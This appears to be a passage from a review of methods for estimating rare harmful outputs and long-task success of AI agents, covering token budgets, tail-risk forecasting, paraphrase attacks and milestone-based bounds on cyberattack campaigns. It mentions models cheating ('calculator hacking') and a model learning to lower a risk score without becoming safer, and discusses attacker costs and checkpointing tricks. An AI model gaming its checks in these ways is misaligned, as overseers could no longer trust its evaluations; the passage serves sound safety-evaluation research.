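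A flat curve is more reassuring, but it can mislead when it is flat at zero. The curve for "The Last Ones" would have been flat at zero for every budget below 30 million tokens. A lack of new successes also doesn't prove that the curve has levelled off. If 20 unfinished runs double their budget and none succeeds, the chance that such a run would succeed during the extra work could still be as high as 13.9%.

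The evaluator then has to compare the curve with what attackers can afford. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a run of 10 million tokens in the example costs $20 and succeeds 15% of the time, so a success costs about $133 on average. A run of 50 million tokens costs $100 and succeeds 45% of the time, or about $222 per success. Both averages are slightly too high because a successful run can stop before its limit, but an ordinary criminal could afford either.

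Evaluators' token limits can be small compared with what heavy users consume. According to Udinmwen, some AI researchers' coding agents cost $23,000 a day. At the assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would buy 11.5 billion tokens, enough for 230 runs of 50 million tokens each.

Completing a task costs less when tokens get cheaper, and AISI finds that newer models also need fewer tokens for some tasks. If the price fell tenfold, a criminal who could afford 50 million tokens at the time of the test could afford 500 million. The model would be the same, but the relevant success rate would now be the one at 500 million tokens, perhaps beyond the largest budget anyone had tested. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer can't withdraw them once the price has fallen. Cheaper attempts may also attract more attackers.

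### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

Testing every model at a billion tokens per run would be slow and expensive, but some runs do get that long. According to AISI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not make on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

AISI lists predicting high-budget results from low-budget runs as an open question and says it is developing methods to do so. One starting point is the link between the time a task takes a human and the tokens a model needs. According to AISI, an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a 20-hour task should take tens of millions if the number grows in proportion. This estimate fits the results on "The Last Ones", and an evaluator could have used it to conclude in advance that failures at 2.5 million tokens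 were only weak evidence that a model couldn't complete the task.

The rule is too imprecise for calculating a success rate. AISI reports that token use grows roughly in proportion to human time or somewhat more slowly, but also that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A working week is 2,400 minutes, so proportional growth from a few thousand tokens would reach only millions. The two descriptions give token budgets for a week-long task that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

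The alternative is to extend the model's own curve, which should work best where success already rises smoothly over several budgets. It can't work for a task with no successes yet. Predicting an agent's performance on a long task from shorter ones is also difficult because lengthening a task can make a model less accurate even on the early steps that both versions share. Zhao found this in four experiments that asked two open models for twice as many steps. The models became less accurate mostly because the longer version came with longer lists to read.

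## 2025 and 2026: from one attempt to many

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of how a model can pass a test and still fail many times in use. A developer might test a new model on a million requests, and users might then send it ten billion. If one request in 100 million would make the model do something harmful, the test will probably contain no such request, but the users' requests will include about 100. Similarly, one person who keeps trying to get a harmful response is more likely to succeed than someone who tries once.

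The formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)^n, works only if p is known and the tries are independent. But p is often too small to measure, and tries at the same task are rarely independent.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Early work on such small probabilities used language models so tiny that researchers could check the estimates by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) fed random text to models with one to four layers and estimated how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 inputs, and ordinary sampling usually finds no instance of such a rare token in that many.

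In one group of methods, a form of importance sampling, Wu and Hilton altered the inputs to favour text that was likely to produce the rare token. In the other group, they examined the numbers inside the model just before it picks a token, and extrapolated from their usual range to the unusual values that would produce the rare token. For the best method in this group, they split each set of numbers into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

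Both groups of methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that cause the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function for which nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Its outputs look random, so the probability of each one is still easy to estimate. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaved only in response to a well-hidden cue.

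### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, moved from toy models to Anthropic's commercial ones. For each request, they start from the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This chance differs between requests even when every answer in the test is harmless. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the highest chance grows with the number of requests.

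The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the share of requests that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The highest score among n requests should be close to the score that a share of 1/n exceeds:

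ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the exponent in the riskiest request's probability shrinks by the same fraction. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so it is forecast to fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

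| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They made these forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

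The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the misses must be very large. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

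To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to each request and searched them for a telltale word. The average error in this test was only a factor of about 1.5.

A harmful answer that is very unlikely on any one request can become likely over many. If the chance is one in a million per request, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Forecasts of this combined chance based on 1,000 requests were off by a factor of 20 on average.

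The method assumes that the line stays straight and that the test contains every kind of request that matters. Schwarzer and Niekum checked it on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as unwanted if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the next 2,050.

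They trace such errors partly to rare kinds of request. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contains only ordinary prompts, a line fitted to their scores can't predict how such an attack will score.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, which used artificial tasks and small models, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

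### Asking the same question 10,000 times

The forecasts need a probability for every test request, and measuring each one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the compute needed. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, which they make by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more common.

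Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Jones and colleagues could use either these estimates or those from the method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* in their forecasts.

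Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each of 313 harmful requests. The requests used no tricks to get around the model's safeguards. The table compares the results with those from a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | In 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
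| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these cases may be false alarms, because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The judge must have been more reliable than that, at least on Olmo-3's answers, because it flagged any for only 18% of requests. But with so many tries, even a very good judge's errors can account for much of the apparent risk.

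Rewording a request can raise the chance of a harmful answer more than repeating it does. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. Phi-4 answered a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully about once in a million tries, but it answered the worst paraphrase harmfully 19% of the time. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent person could obtain.

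They then used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. The split was random, so paraphrases of the same question probably appeared on both sides, which makes the test easier than predicting answers to new questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only small models that don't reason before answering.

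In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. At OpenAI, they took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next answer, and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, for which they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2.

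Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did about as well as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though it did better on the kinds that changed most. The team set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000. At that rate, a billion answers would include about 30,000 cases, so even a simulation based on real conversations could miss rare failures.

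All these studies concern single harmful answers, which take only one success to get. A long task takes several successes in order, so the chance of completing it also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

### Progress lost and progress kept

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a "clean sheet", a test record with no successes, proves about a campaign. In their task, the agent must pass k milestones in order, and the campaign allows B attempts, each at a single milestone. In the simplest version, every attempt succeeds with the same small probability p.

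If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can begin at almost any of the B attempts, and each possible streak has probability p^k. The chance of completing the task is therefore about

Bp^k.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes in total, however many failures come between them. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

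(Bp)^k/k!.

With four milestones, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 attempts, the first formula gives 1 in 10 billion and the second about 1 in 240,000. An exact calculation puts the second figure at 1 in 275,000. The gap grows quickly with the budget, as exact figures for the second case show:

| Attempts | Failure erases all progress | Agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 275,000 |
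| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 53 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Many real tasks lie between these extremes. A stolen password may still work after the next step of an attack fails, but a defender who notices the failure may lock the intruder out. If the agent can save its progress once, after the second of four milestones, the chance of completing the task in 100 attempts is about B²p⁴/2, or 1 in 200 million. Attackers can sometimes create these checkpoints by copying the agent's state before a hard step, though they can't save the state of the network they are attacking.

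The amount of evidence an evaluator needs differs just as much. Suppose the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that a campaign of a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a task with four milestones. The evaluator needs about 1,200 failed attempts if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress. If the campaign has ten times as many attempts, the number of failures needed rises by about 80% in the first case and tenfold in the second.

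The position of the checkpoints also affects which milestones are worth testing. If a checkpoint separates a stretch of three milestones from a single one, an agent with a large budget will almost certainly get past the single milestone eventually. Failures at that milestone are therefore of little use in predicting the campaign's outcome, and the evaluator should divide nearly all the tests equally among the other three.

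### Forty failures reconsidered

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their method to Google DeepMind's "Implement paper" task, on which the Gemini models had failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how large a campaign could be while these failures still gave 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion was at most 1%.

An agent that loses all progress at each failure must pass four milestones in a row. If every milestone has the same success rate p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%, the highest shared rate that is still plausible after forty failures. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Unequal rates make it lower. A streak of four can begin at B − 3 points in a campaign of B attempts, so the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

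That count slightly overstates the risk, because a failed streak can use up several attempts before the next one begins. A computer-assisted proof divides the plausible success rates into about 1.3 million regions and bounds the risk in each, which extends the limit to 185 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same forty failures cover only 10 attempts.

An agent that kept its progress and had an 8.8% success rate at every milestone would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The forty failures can't rule out such an agent at the chosen confidence level.

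The figure of 1 in 16,600 is lower than DeepMind's bound of 1 in 2,700 for one run, although both come from the same failures. DeepMind's bound is a Bayesian credible limit, which depends on its priors, while the new figure is a confidence limit. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the model is safer.

The size of the campaign that a record covers also depends heavily on the number of milestones and tests:

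| Milestones | Failures at each | Attempts covered if failure erases all progress | Attempts covered if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Using six milestones instead of four, with ten failures at each, raises the first limit from 169 attempts to more than 222,000. As with DeepMind's Bayesian bound, dividing a task more finely makes a model look safer if the agent also fails at every new milestone. The last column is much less sensitive to the number of milestones, and it is safer to use when nobody knows how much progress a failure would erase.

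### Conditions the test doesn't check

The limits allow for an agent that remembers earlier attempts, changes its strategy or takes advice from a person. But they assume that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever has happened so far in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't test this assumption.

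The condition fails if the tests start from prepared states unlike those in a real campaign. Small differences in success rates compound across milestones, so doubling the rate at each of four milestones makes four successes in a row 16 times as likely.

The agent must also have no route to the goal that bypasses the milestones. Suppose a shortcut that nobody included among the milestones works once in 1,000 attempts. Over 169 attempts, that shortcut alone would give the agent a 16% chance of finishing at least once, although the record supposedly limits the chance to 1%. In Højmark and colleagues' scavenger hunt, many successful runs left the prescribed path, which suggests that this is a realistic worry.

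Extrapolating from one attempt to many also assumes that the agent does not improve during the campaign. But it could learn from error messages, and the person using it could reword the instructions, as Angell and colleagues did, or switch to a newer model. Test results for today's agent therefore don't limit what a better one could do with the remaining attempts.

Repeated failure might also make an agent worse, for example if its earlier mistakes remain in the text it is working from. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three consecutive tries. Three independent tries at the first-try rate would be expected to solve 98.6%, and the paper attributes the gap to mistakes left over from earlier tries.

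The paper's other data make that explanation less certain. An agent that started afresh each time solved 33.2% of tasks on one try and 49.5% within five, while the formula predicts 86.7% within five. This gap is larger than the first, even though no mistakes could carry over between tries. Some tasks are much harder than others, which could explain much of the first gap too.

### One cause behind every attempt

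A hidden common cause can make the calculation fail even if the tests perfectly measure the average success rate at each milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones, two attempts and an agent that keeps its progress. A hidden factor is present in a share r of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent.

An evaluator who starts a new campaign for each test of either milestone will find a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the agent completes the task with probability r, because the first success guarantees the second. If r is 1%, the true chance is 1 in 100, while multiplication gives 1 in 10,000. With four milestones and four attempts, the true chance would still be 1 in 100, but multiplication would give 1 in 100 million.

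*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes a milder version, in which successes cluster in an agent's good sessions. In a cyberattack, the hidden factor might be a flaw in some networks that makes every step easy.

In such a case, the forty failures are much weaker evidence. Even if every test attempt used a fresh network, 8.8% of networks could plausibly have the flaw, and an agent could complete the task on any of those in four attempts. The failures therefore could not support a 1% limit for any campaign long enough to finish the task. Supporting that limit would take 368 failures, each on a fresh network, and dividing the task into milestones would not reduce that number. If the evaluator used the same test network throughout, the forty failures would count as only one observation of whether the flaw was present.

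A common cause also makes repetition less useful. If a task has one milestone with a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the same hidden flaw determines whether every attempt succeeds, the chance stays at 1%. An attacker who can try 100 different networks gets a new chance with each one, which brings the figure back to 63%. Assuming independence can therefore make a long task look too hard for one campaign and make repeated attempts against a single target look too promising.

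Experiments show that the outcomes of repeated attempts often share causes. *Built on Broken Assumptions* tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests, with eight runs of each chain. Depending on the model, the agents completed 38% to 67% of the chains on the first run and 60% to 84% in at least one of the eight. If every chain had a 38% success rate and the runs were independent, an agent would have completed 98% of the chains at least once in eight runs. On 19 of the chains, every model failed in every run.

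Different models also tended to fail in the same place. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that when two models both failed at a chain, their first failure came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions were unrelated. Switching models may therefore help an attacker less than it seems.

A model's success rate on the first try isn't enough to predict how much repeated tries will help. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a small model solved 8% of one set of arithmetic problems on the first try and 98% within 32 tries. On a set of multiplication problems, its success rate started higher, at 14%, but reached only 84%.

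*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction. If the outcomes of any two tries have a correlation of ρ, then n tries are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 tries count as about nine, and no number of tries counts as more than ten. The paper calls the rule crude, and an evaluator can't apply it to a clean sheet. Estimating the correlation requires some successes, because forty failures look the same whether or not they share a cause.
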